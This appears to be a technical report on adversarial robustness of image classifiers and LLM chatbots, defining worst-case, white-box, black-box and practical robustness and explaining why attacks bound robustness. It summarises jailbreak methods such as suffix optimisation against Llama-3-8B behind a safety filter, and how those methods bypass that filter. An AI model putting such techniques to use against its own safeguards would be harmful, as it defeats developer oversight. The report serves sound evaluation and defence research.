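# Worst-case, white-box and black-box robustness: what each means, how they bound one another, and what an attack can prove

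## What do worst-case, white-box, black-box and practical robustness mean?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model still works correctly when someone picks inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe how changes too small for a person to see can lead a classifier to assign a completely different label with high confidence. An input designed to cause such an error is an *adversarial example*.

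Chatbots built on large language models have a similar weakness. Developers train a chatbot to refuse some requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets it to comply anyway. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) regard jailbreaks as an instance of the problem that researchers had studied for a decade in other models.

Suppose that a company calls its image classifier robust, or its chatbot. It may be making any of four claims.

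| Kind of robustness | Image classifier | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case | No permitted change to the picture produces a wrong label. | No permitted change to a harmful request produces the forbidden answer. |
| White-box | An attacker who has the classifier's parameters and knows its defences finds no such change. | An attacker who has the model's parameters and knows its filters finds no such prompt. |
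| Black-box | An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the results, or practise on a different classifier, finds no such change. | An attacker who can only send prompts and read the results, or practise on a different model, finds no such prompt. |
| Practical | People with a reason to fool the classifier do not manage it at a cost they will accept. | People who want the forbidden answer do not get it at a cost they will accept. |

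Each claim is normally stated as the percentage of test pictures or requests for which it holds. These percentages can differ widely. A chatbot could meet the practical standard for every request on a test list and the worst-case standard for none.

### The threat model

The table leaves open which changes are permitted, what counts as a failure and how many resources the attacker can use. A *threat model* specifies all three. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities further into the changes the attacker may make and the resources available for finding an effective one.

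The goal of an attack on an image classifier is usually easy to state. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With a chatbot, someone also has to decide whether a reply is a failure. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines success through a judge. The attacker transforms a harmful request into a jailbreak prompt, the model replies, and the judge decides whether the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge uses the original because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable. Some judges look for the wording of a refusal and others are language models, so a robustness figure for a chatbot means little unless the reader knows which judge was used.

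The *permitted set* contains all the inputs that the attacker may submit in place of a given original. It must be limited because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, for which "dog" is the right answer. For images, the usual limit is on how much each pixel value may change. Several of the defences that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested on small photographs assume a change of at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. For chatbots, a common choice is to leave the harmful request intact and let the attacker append a short suffix, for instance 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). Xu and colleagues also forbid their attacker to retrain the model or write the opening words of its reply.

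These limits are conventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, calls the pixel bound "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so the rotated picture lies outside the permitted set even though it misleads no human viewer. A classifier that fails on it has a real weakness, but the failure does not refute a claim of robustness within the pixel bound. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the threat model its developers stated.

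### Two ways to put a number on it

For a fixed permitted set, Carlini and colleagues define robustness through the worst loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an original input, $y$ is its correct answer, and the pair comes from a distribution $\mathcal{X}$, which in practice means a test set. The function $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from $x$, and the condition under the "max" limits that distance to the budget $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the answer from the model $f$ gets worse. The "max" gives the loss on the most damaging permitted input for each original, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages these losses over the test set.

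If the loss is 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the share of test inputs for which at least one permitted change causes a failure. If 30 out of 100 pictures have such a change, the result is 0.30 and worst-case robustness is 70%. The measure takes the worst case around each test input and then averages across the inputs. Uesato and colleagues distinguish it from the worst loss over every input the model could ever meet, which is harsher and much harder to determine.

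The alternative drops the budget and measures the smallest change that causes a failure:

$$d(x,y) \;=\; \min_{x'\,\in\,A(x,y)} \mathcal{D}(x,x')$$

The model's score is the average, or sometimes the median, of $d(x,y)$ over the test set, and a larger distance means a safer model. $A(x,y)$ is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker. In an untargeted attack it contains every $x'$ with $f(x')\neq y$, and in a targeted attack it contains every $x'$ with $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants.

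For a single picture, the two measures carry the same information. If the smallest harmful change is 5/255, the picture fails at a budget of 8/255 and passes at 4/255. Averaged over many pictures, the two measures can disagree. Suppose the smallest harmful change is 8/255 for every picture with one classifier, but with another it is 1/255 for half the pictures and 15/255 for the rest. The average distance is 8/255 for both, but at a budget of 4/255 the first classifier has a worst-case robustness of 100% and the second has 50%. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of real defences against the same attack can also change with the budget, so they plot accuracy over a range of budgets.

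Average-case testing draws inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails on one in a billion draws has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them. Under worst-case robustness, that one input still counts as a failure if it is in the permitted set, however unlikely it is to be drawn by chance.

### Worst-case and white-box robustness

*Worst-case robustness* is the share of test inputs for which no member of the permitted set makes the model fail, whether or not anyone can find one. Once the permitted set and failure are defined, it is a fact about the model, so more skilled attackers or better attacks don't change it. Usually nobody can compute it. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, for example, allows more than 10^89 combinations.

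White-box, black-box and practical robustness all depend on the attacker as well as the model. *White-box robustness* is robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its defence, including the parameters (the numbers set by training) and the gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the loss. The one customary exception is that when a defence draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, the attacker needs to know only how it draws them, not the numbers themselves.

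People use "white-box robustness" in two senses. The first is robustness against the best possible attacker with full access to the model, Carlini and colleagues' "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends as much time as the optimal attack requires. With unlimited computation, this attacker could try every permitted input, so robustness in this sense would equal worst-case robustness. The second is a measurement of how often the model withstood a particular attack run with full access.

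Measured white-box robustness can vary widely with the attack used. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 50 harmful requests to attack the chatbot model Llama-3-8B behind a filter meant to catch adversarial prompts. Their attack, which improves a suffix step by step, succeeded 36% of the time when every request started from the same initial suffix and the attack ran for up to 100 steps. Reusing the suffix found for one request as the starting point for the next raised the success rate to 88%, and allowing up to 500 steps raised it to 99.3%. Measured robustness was therefore 64%, 12% or 0.7% for the same model and the same attacker access, so such a figure should be reported with the name of the attack.

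### Grades of black-box access

*Black-box robustness* is robustness against an attacker who cannot look inside the model. Black-box settings vary widely, mainly in what the attacker gets back from a query.

With *score-based* access, the model returns a probability for each possible label or, in a language model, for each possible next token. With *decision-based* access, it returns only the label or the text of the reply. An attacker who cannot query the target before the real attempt must rely on a *transfer attack*, finding an input that fools a substitute model and hoping that it also fools the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who cannot reach the victim's detection software. It also describes hybrid attacks, which combine a substitute model with queries to the target.

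*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes when the classifier returns less information. The classifier was a standard one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to make it output a label chosen by the attacker. When all the scores are available, the attacker repeatedly adds random noise to the picture and records how the probability of the chosen label changes, to estimate which direction raises it. The attacker then moves the picture a step in that direction, keeps it within the pixel bound and starts again. This succeeded for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

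An attacker who sees only the label has no score to improve, so Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute by adding noise to the picture many times and measuring the share of noisy copies that still received the wanted label. The attack succeeded for 90% of pictures, at a median of 2.7 million queries. It needed far more queries than an attack that sees scores, but its success rate was less than ten percentage points lower. This result is for one undefended classifier and an attacker allowed a very large number of queries. Under a limit of 10,000, the success rates would have been much lower.

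Sources use these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) applies "gray-box" to every attack that queries the target and "black-box" only to transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues count an attacker with limited time as black-box. In this report, "black-box" covers score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks.

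### Adaptive attacks

An *adaptive attack* is designed to target a particular defence after that defence is fixed. "White-box" describes the attacker's access, so an attack can be either one without the other.

GCG, a widely used method for finding jailbreak suffixes, requires white-box access because it uses the model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run it unchanged against a new defence, which makes the test white-box but not adaptive. *Output Randomization* (2021) includes an adaptive black-box attacker, who knows the defence and the kind of randomness it uses but can only send the model inputs and see its outputs.

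One evaluation can also mix the two properties. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had all claimed white-box robustness. For some defences, gradients were a poor guide, and a score-based or decision-based method worked better as part of the adaptive attack. NIST, by contrast, includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks. Readers of a "white-box evaluation" should therefore check whether anyone tailored the attack to the defence.

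### Practical robustness

*Practical robustness* is how well a deployed system holds up against attackers with realistic knowledge, time, money and risk of detection. It has no agreed formula. One candidate is the work factor used in classical security, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying. After ten attempts the attack success rate is 100% for both. To capture the difference, they ran three attacks on ten models and counted the arithmetic operations each attack used. An attack that tries ready-made jailbreak templates eventually succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and on 94% against one fourteen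 times larger. The computation needed to succeed on half the requests changed much more, rising from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations per request. Some of that rise is probably just the extra computation needed to run a bigger model, which an attacker using a company's online service would not have to supply directly.

Computation is only one constraint on an attacker. Suya and colleagues mention query rate limits, fees, and the wish to avoid suspicion. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that then charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Nasr and colleagues leave out such constraints and give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to defeat. Both are reasonable things to measure, but results from the two kinds of study are not interchangeable.

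### When "upper" and "lower" change places

So far, a higher number has meant a safer model. Many papers instead report risk or attack success rate, which is higher for less safe models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the largest risk over all admissible attacks. Converting between the two scales therefore turns every upper bound into a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks to find an upper bound on robustness, while Uesato and colleagues write that any attack gives a lower bound on risk. These claims are consistent. If an attack succeeds on 30 requests out of 100, the worst-case success rate is at least 30% and worst-case robustness is at most 70%.

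For image classifiers, the conversion also depends on which pictures each rate is computed over. Dong and colleagues compute accuracy under attack over all test pictures, but an untargeted attack's success rate only over the pictures the classifier originally labelled correctly. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 45%.

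## Why does an attack give an upper bound on worst-case robustness?

For a test input $x$, such as a photograph or a harmful request, let $S(x)$ be its permitted set. For each $x'$ in $S(x)$, let $c(x')$ be 1 if the model handles $x'$ correctly and 0 if it fails. The input counts towards worst-case robustness only if every member of $S(x)$ scores 1, so its worst-case score is the minimum of $c$ over $S(x)$.

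An attack $a$, however it works, ends by submitting one member of the set, $a(x)$. One member cannot score below the minimum over all of them:

$$c(a(x)) \;\ge\; \min_{x'\in S(x)} c(x')$$

This holds for each of the $n$ inputs in a test set, so it also holds for their averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a(x_i)) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{x'\in S(x_i)} c(x')$$

The left side is robust accuracy under the attack and the right side is worst-case robustness. The derivation requires only that the attack's output lies in the permitted set, so the bound holds whether the attacker followed gradients, sent queries or guessed. Submitting the original input unchanged also counts as an attack, so clean accuracy is an upper bound too, though usually a loose one.

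The same reasoning applies when robustness is measured as a distance. If an attack fools a classifier with a change of 5/255, the smallest change that fools it is at most 5/255.

### A success settles an input and a failure does not

When the attack succeeds, $c(a(x))$ is 0, so the minimum is also 0. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on the input the attack found. When the attack fails, the inequality becomes "1 is at least the minimum", which is true whether the minimum is 0 or 1.

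A failed attack rules out only the inputs it tried. In Chen and colleagues' 100-step runs, for example, the search considered at most 512 candidates per step, or about 51,000 per request, a tiny share of the possible suffixes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack can therefore be useful even without a success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that AI red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, often serves as an "existence proof", which requires only one verified success.

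### True risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give the gap between the two sides of the inequality a name. They work with risk, so higher is worse. The true adversarial risk, $R$, is the average worst-case loss from the previous section. The surrogate risk replaces the maximum with the loss on the one input that a particular attack $a$ returns:

$$\hat{R}(a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(a(x)),y\big)\right].$$

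*Obscurity* is the difference $R-\hat{R}(a)$. A model has high obscurity to an attack if the attack misses many of the model's failing inputs. Obscurity is defined relative to a particular attack, so a model can have high obscurity to a weak attack and almost none to a strong one. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack leaves little obscurity.

Papers normally report the surrogate risk, or one minus it. On every input, the loss that the attack finds is at most the largest possible loss, so any errors are in the same direction and don't cancel when averaged over a larger test set. This differs from ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and errors above and below it tend to cancel as the test set grows.

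Suppose that 80% of inputs have a failing member in their permitted set and that an attack finds one for half of those inputs. A test on ten inputs might give a risk of 30% or 50%. A test on a million inputs will give very nearly 40%, while the true risk is still 80%. The extra data only makes the estimate of the surrogate risk more precise.

Computing obscurity requires the true risk, which is usually unknown, but a second attack can give a lower bound. If one attack gives a risk of 25% and another gives 70% on the same inputs, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 45 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues used this method to show that several published defences were hard to attack with the methods their developers chose but were not robust.

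### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a model handles all ten inputs in a test set correctly when they are unaltered. The set of permitted alterations to each input is small enough to search completely.

| Method | Inputs broken | Robust accuracy | Obscurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 40 points |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 40 points |
| A or B, whichever succeeds | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% | 20 points |
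| Exhaustive search | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20% | none |

Averaging the results of the two attacks gives 60%, and so does reporting only the better attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images, which gives 40%. Both figures are upper bounds on the true 20%, but 40% is closer and requires no further attacks.

The combined figure is valid because submitting A's result if it works, and B's otherwise, is itself an attack. It returns one member of the permitted set for each input, so the same derivation applies. Worst-case robustness doesn't limit the number of tries, though for practical robustness it matters that a real attacker may get only one and cannot know beforehand which method will work.

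Written as a formula, with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks, the comparison is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c(a(x_i)) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a(x_i)).$$

(The formula that Athalye and colleagues print has a maximum over images where their wording calls for a mean. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues has the mean.)

Combining attacks helps more when they break different inputs. If A and B had broken the same four inputs, the combined figure would have stayed at 60%, but if they had broken eight different inputs between them, it would have fallen to the true 20%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise against running many nearly identical attacks.

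*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built this rule into AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if at least one succeeds. One defended classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. One attack left that accuracy unchanged, while the others reduced it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The combined accuracy was 18.50%. The attack that broke nothing has no effect on this figure, but it raises the average of the four accuracies to 43.01%.

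But the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-input result, as Carlini and colleagues observe. For another CIFAR-10 classifier, combining the attacks lowered accuracy only from 59.54% to 59.53%, or one image in a test set of 10,000. Per-input reporting still helps because nobody has to know in advance which attack will be strongest.

Averaging over attacks can loosen the bound and also rank defences in the wrong order. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average performance against many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, explains that a score of 60% would mean that an adversary who picks a type of permitted change at random, then picks one of the attacks for it at random, fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this. According to Carlini, stronger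 attacks had already shown that the defence with the best average on CIFAR-10 was less accurate than a rival under every distance measure.

### Stronger attacks can only tighten the bound

Suppose a researcher lists every test input that any attack has broken. A new attack can add inputs to the list but cannot remove any, because anyone can still run the failing inputs already found. The upper bound therefore falls or stays the same with each attack, and it never drops below worst-case robustness.

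This applies to the running list, not to each new attack's own score. No attack is the strongest on every model, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so one that did better on other models may break fewer inputs on this one. If a new attack breaks only inputs 7 and 8 in the ten-input example, its own robust accuracy is 80%, which looks weak beside A and B. But adding its results to theirs lowers the bound to the true 20%.

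A badly implemented attack still gives a valid bound if its successes are real. DEEPSEC reported that a simple one-step attack on a classifier of handwritten digits succeeded 30.4% of the time, and Carlini's own implementation reached 66% on the same model. Both figures are correct as minimum success rates, but it is a mistake to treat 30.4% as an estimate of how vulnerable the classifier is.

Later attacks have mostly lowered published robust accuracies, as the argument predicts. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Some of the original papers had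 tested only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may not mean much. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, allows for such revisions by showing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

An upper bound of zero is exact, since robustness cannot be negative. Obscurity can account for no more than the measured robust accuracy. If a valid attack leaves 0.7% robustness, better attacks can lower the figure by at most 0.7 percentage points. If it leaves 60%, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and ruling out the low end of that range requires a lower bound from another method.

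### When the bound fails

An attack gives an upper bound only if its output is in the permitted set. Researchers break this condition when they test a defence against changes it was not meant to withstand, as DEEPSEC did with defences designed for small changes to every pixel. Athalye and colleagues kept their attacks within the limits each defence's developers had set, so the failures they found contradicted the developers' claims.

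A permitted set can also be too large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, and DEEPSEC included budgets of up to 0.6. A bound computed with such a budget is formally correct, but the original label is no longer right for every picture in the set.

An attack on a language model can leave the permitted set of inputs without anyone noticing. The search may work on a sequence of tokens that the model never receives, because the tokenizer splits the finished prompt differently. When Chen and colleagues stopped forcing the two sequences to match, their attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 88% to 9.3%. They scored each prompt as the model received it, so their figures are valid. If they had counted successes inside the search, they could have reported a rate that no one could reproduce by typing the prompts.

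**False successes.** A judge that marks harmless replies as harmful can push the supposed upper bound below the true value. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured success rate as

$$\text{measured rate} \;=\; \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha \;+\; \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If $\alpha$ is 10%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 20%, the measured rate is 27%. A researcher would then report that robustness is at most 73%, although the model withstood the attack on 90% of requests and its worst-case robustness might be 85%. Missed successes are less serious, because they only make the bound looser.

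Some false successes are easy to recognise. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker. They also examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without failing. The problem may be widespread. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels and found that the judges overstated attack success and were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

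Combining attempts on each input can make this worse, because one false success marks the input as broken. With ten attempts and a 5% false-positive rate on each, a judge whose errors are independent would wrongly mark about 40% of the inputs that no attempt had broken. The effect may be smaller in practice. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used human ratings to correct for judge errors and found that repeated sampling was often less affected than a single reply, because most runs contained several harmful replies. Having a person read each claimed success is slower but removes most of the doubt.

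Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and some defences add randomness deliberately. One bad reply therefore refutes the claim that a model never gives a forbidden answer, but not a claim about how often it fails, for which $c(x')$ has to be the probability that the model handles $x'$ correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. Earlier researchers had reported 31%, using one reply per request and a different judge.

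Athalye and colleagues applied a stricter rule to randomised image classifiers, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. A picture that fools a classifier half the time would pass that test by luck about once in a thousand attempts. They still reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% for a defence that randomly resizes and pads its pictures. Croce and Hein instead ran randomised classifiers five times and chose, for each picture, the attack that did best on average. Choosing the best of several noisy averages still favours lucky draws slightly, so it is safer to rerun the chosen pictures with fresh randomness before reporting a figure.

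The upper bound on robustness holds exactly for the inputs tested, but extending it to all inputs of the same kind adds sampling error. For 50 randomly chosen requests and a 30% success rate, that error is about 13 percentage points either way, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Bias from selecting the inputs is harder to correct. DEEPSEC tested its defences only on altered pictures that had already fooled an undefended model. For one attack, only 134 of 1,000 pictures met that condition, and the attack then succeeded on 39% of those, or about 52. The upper bound for the full 1,000 is therefore about 95%, not 61%.

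## Does robustness to white-box attackers imply robustness to black-box attackers?

According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box robustness "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". This is true of the best possible attacker of each kind, but not necessarily of any two particular attacks. Published robustness figures come from particular attacks.

### Why it holds for the best attackers

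Suppose a black-box attacker has a method that finds a failing input with 10,000 queries. An attacker who has the model's parameters can run the same method on their own copy of the model instead of sending queries. If they use only what the black-box attacker would have seen, such as the label without its score, the method gets the same answers and finds the same failing input.

A white-box attacker can therefore copy every black-box method, and may also have better ones that use the parameters. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the black-box methods that fit a given budget, $\mathcal{W}$ the white-box methods that fit it, and $R(a)$ the robust accuracy under method $a$. Then

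$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{W}} R(a) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{B}} R(a).$$

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a black-box attacker cannot run a method that reads the parameters.

Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers only if both have equal computing resources, including the computation needed to run the model. A black-box attacker's queries run on the company's hardware, but a white-box attacker needs their own. Someone with a stolen copy of a large language model and no suitable hardware might be worse at attacking it than an ordinary customer.

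The white-box attacker must also know everything the black-box attacker knows, which is not guaranteed. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) lists the training data among the capabilities of some black-box attackers but not of white-box ones. A white-box attacker who has the target model may have little need for the data, but without it cannot run a black-box attack that uses it.

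### From certificates to clean accuracy

A *certificate* is a proof that no input in the permitted set changes the model's decision. If $R_{\text{cert}}$ is the share of test inputs that the model handles correctly and for which someone has such a proof, the full order is

$$R_{\text{cert}} \le R_{\text{worst}} \le R_{\text{white}} \le R_{\text{black}} \le A_{\text{clean}}.$$

$R_{\text{worst}}$ is worst-case robustness, $R_{\text{white}}$ and $R_{\text{black}}$ are the robust accuracies under the best attackers of each kind, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is clean accuracy. The first inequality holds because every certified input counts towards worst-case robustness. The second holds because the best attacker can only submit members of the permitted set. The third is the result just proved. The fourth holds because a black-box attacker can always submit the original input unchanged. All five figures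 must use the same test inputs, permitted set and definition of failure.

For some image classifier, the five values might be 20%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 95%. Suppose a researcher runs a white-box attack and measures a robust accuracy of 70%. This is a valid upper bound on the 35% and the 45%. But it is also higher than the 60%, so anyone who expects at least 70% robustness against black-box attackers will be wrong by ten percentage points.

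In general, a measured white-box figure $M$ is a safe estimate for black-box attackers only if

$$M - R_{\text{white}} \;\le\; R_{\text{black}} - R_{\text{white}}.$$

The left side is the share of inputs that the best white-box attacker would break but this attack missed. The right side is the advantage that full knowledge gives. In the example, the attack missed 25 points and full knowledge gave an advantage of 15. Researchers normally know neither quantity, so they need some other reason to believe the search was nearly optimal. Chen and colleagues describe measured white-box robustness as an upper bound on the worst case and a "conservative lower bound" for less informed attackers. The upper bound always holds, but whether the lower bound holds depends on the quality of the search.

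A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, so one remedy is to include them in the white-box evaluation and count the model as robust on an input only if every attack fails. The resulting robust accuracy cannot exceed the robust accuracy under any black-box attack in the collection. AutoAttack does this to some extent, because one of its four attacks, Square, uses only queries. A black-box attack outside the collection might still reduce accuracy further, and some have, often because the white-box attacks relied on misleading gradients.

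Particular attacks can also violate the last inequality in the chain. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) measured how often language models complied with harmful requests, both as written and after rewriting by each of 16 black-box attacks. Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of the original requests but an average of 24.8% of the rewritten ones, perhaps because some rewritten requests confused the model. The inequality still holds for the best black-box attacker, who would also try the original requests and so succeed at least 55.2% of the time.

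### Knowledge saves queries and computation

Some deterministic models have finitely many permitted inputs, such as an image classifier whose input pixels each have 256 possible values. With unlimited queries to such a model, a black-box attacker could try every permitted input, just as an unlimited white-box attacker could, so knowing the parameters would add nothing. The difference between white-box and black-box attackers therefore comes from their limited resources.

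Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as the ends of a scale measured in queries. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack, with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training examples. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training examples. An attacker who also had the training examples could rebuild the classifier without any queries, provided the learning algorithm used no randomness.

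They prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Each query in their setting has a yes-or-no answer, so $q$ queries can lead the attacker to at most $2^q$ different plans for altering inputs. If no single plan works against more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced, then

$$q \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s},$$

where $\kappa$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $s$ at one in a million and $\kappa$ at 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. That is a modest number, but the bound can be much larger. Głuch and Urbanke also study a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. On an artificial two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the training set, because learning where the classifier errs in one place reveals little about other places. They suspect that neural networks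 are much easier to attack with few queries.

Limits on an attacker's computation can matter as well as limits on queries. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task and a classifier for which an attacker with unlimited computation can find failing inputs, but no efficient attacker can without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. Worst-case robustness can therefore be much lower than robustness against every attacker who could exist in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may legitimately rely on computational difficulty.

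But some tasks have no such protection. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) consider inputs made of $n$ independently drawn parts and a classifier with a constant error rate on unaltered inputs. They prove that an efficient attack with only black-box access finds failing inputs by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ parts. The proof does not directly apply to photographs or text, because neighbouring pixels and words depend on each other.

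### What one result proves about the others

The table shows what follows when one attack succeeds or fails on one test input. "Best" means the best attacker with at least the resources of the attack that was run.

| Observed result | Worst case | Best white-box attacker | Best black-box attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box success | A failing input exists | Succeeds | Unknown |
| Black-box success | A failing input exists | Succeeds | Succeeds, given at least the same access |
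| White-box failure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, unless the white-box search was optimal |
| Black-box failure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A successful black-box attack proves the most because it needs the least access to the model. If a black-box attack breaks 40 of 100 test inputs, robustness is at most 60% in the worst case and against the best white-box or black-box attacker. If a white-box attack breaks the same 40, a black-box attacker might find none of the failing inputs, so robustness against black-box attackers could be as high as clean accuracy. Once a failing input becomes public, a black-box attacker can use it too, since submitting it requires no knowledge of the model.

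### Fresh randomness and secrets

The copying argument still works when a defence draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, because a white-box attacker can draw their own in the same way. A black-box method run on the copy has the same probability of success as on the real system.

Both attackers must also be allowed the same number of submissions. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who sees only labels and repeatedly submits the same input. If a randomized classifier is correct with probability $p$ on each submission, it is correct on all $N$ independent submissions with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.95$ and $N=20$, that is 36%. A white-box evaluation with one submission would measure 95% accuracy on this input, while a black-box attacker with 20 submissions would succeed 64% of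 the time. Fixing the random numbers in advance removes the benefit of resubmitting the same input.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the number its developers had used, accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the pictures. Accuracy stayed constant when the defence used the same noise every time.

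Fixing the noise lowers measured robustness in other cases. Another defence adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Under a gradient-based attack, its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with the same noise every time and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns, it matched the fresh-noise result. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step rather than the randomness. The 21-point drop may mean that fresh noise really left fewer inputs that fail reliably, or only that it made them harder for the attack to find.

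Chen and colleagues suspect the second explanation for language models protected by randomised defences. When their white-box attack could add 20 tokens, measured robustness stayed above 60%. They consider this too high, since 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety filter. Such a figure is therefore a poor guide to what black-box attackers might achieve.

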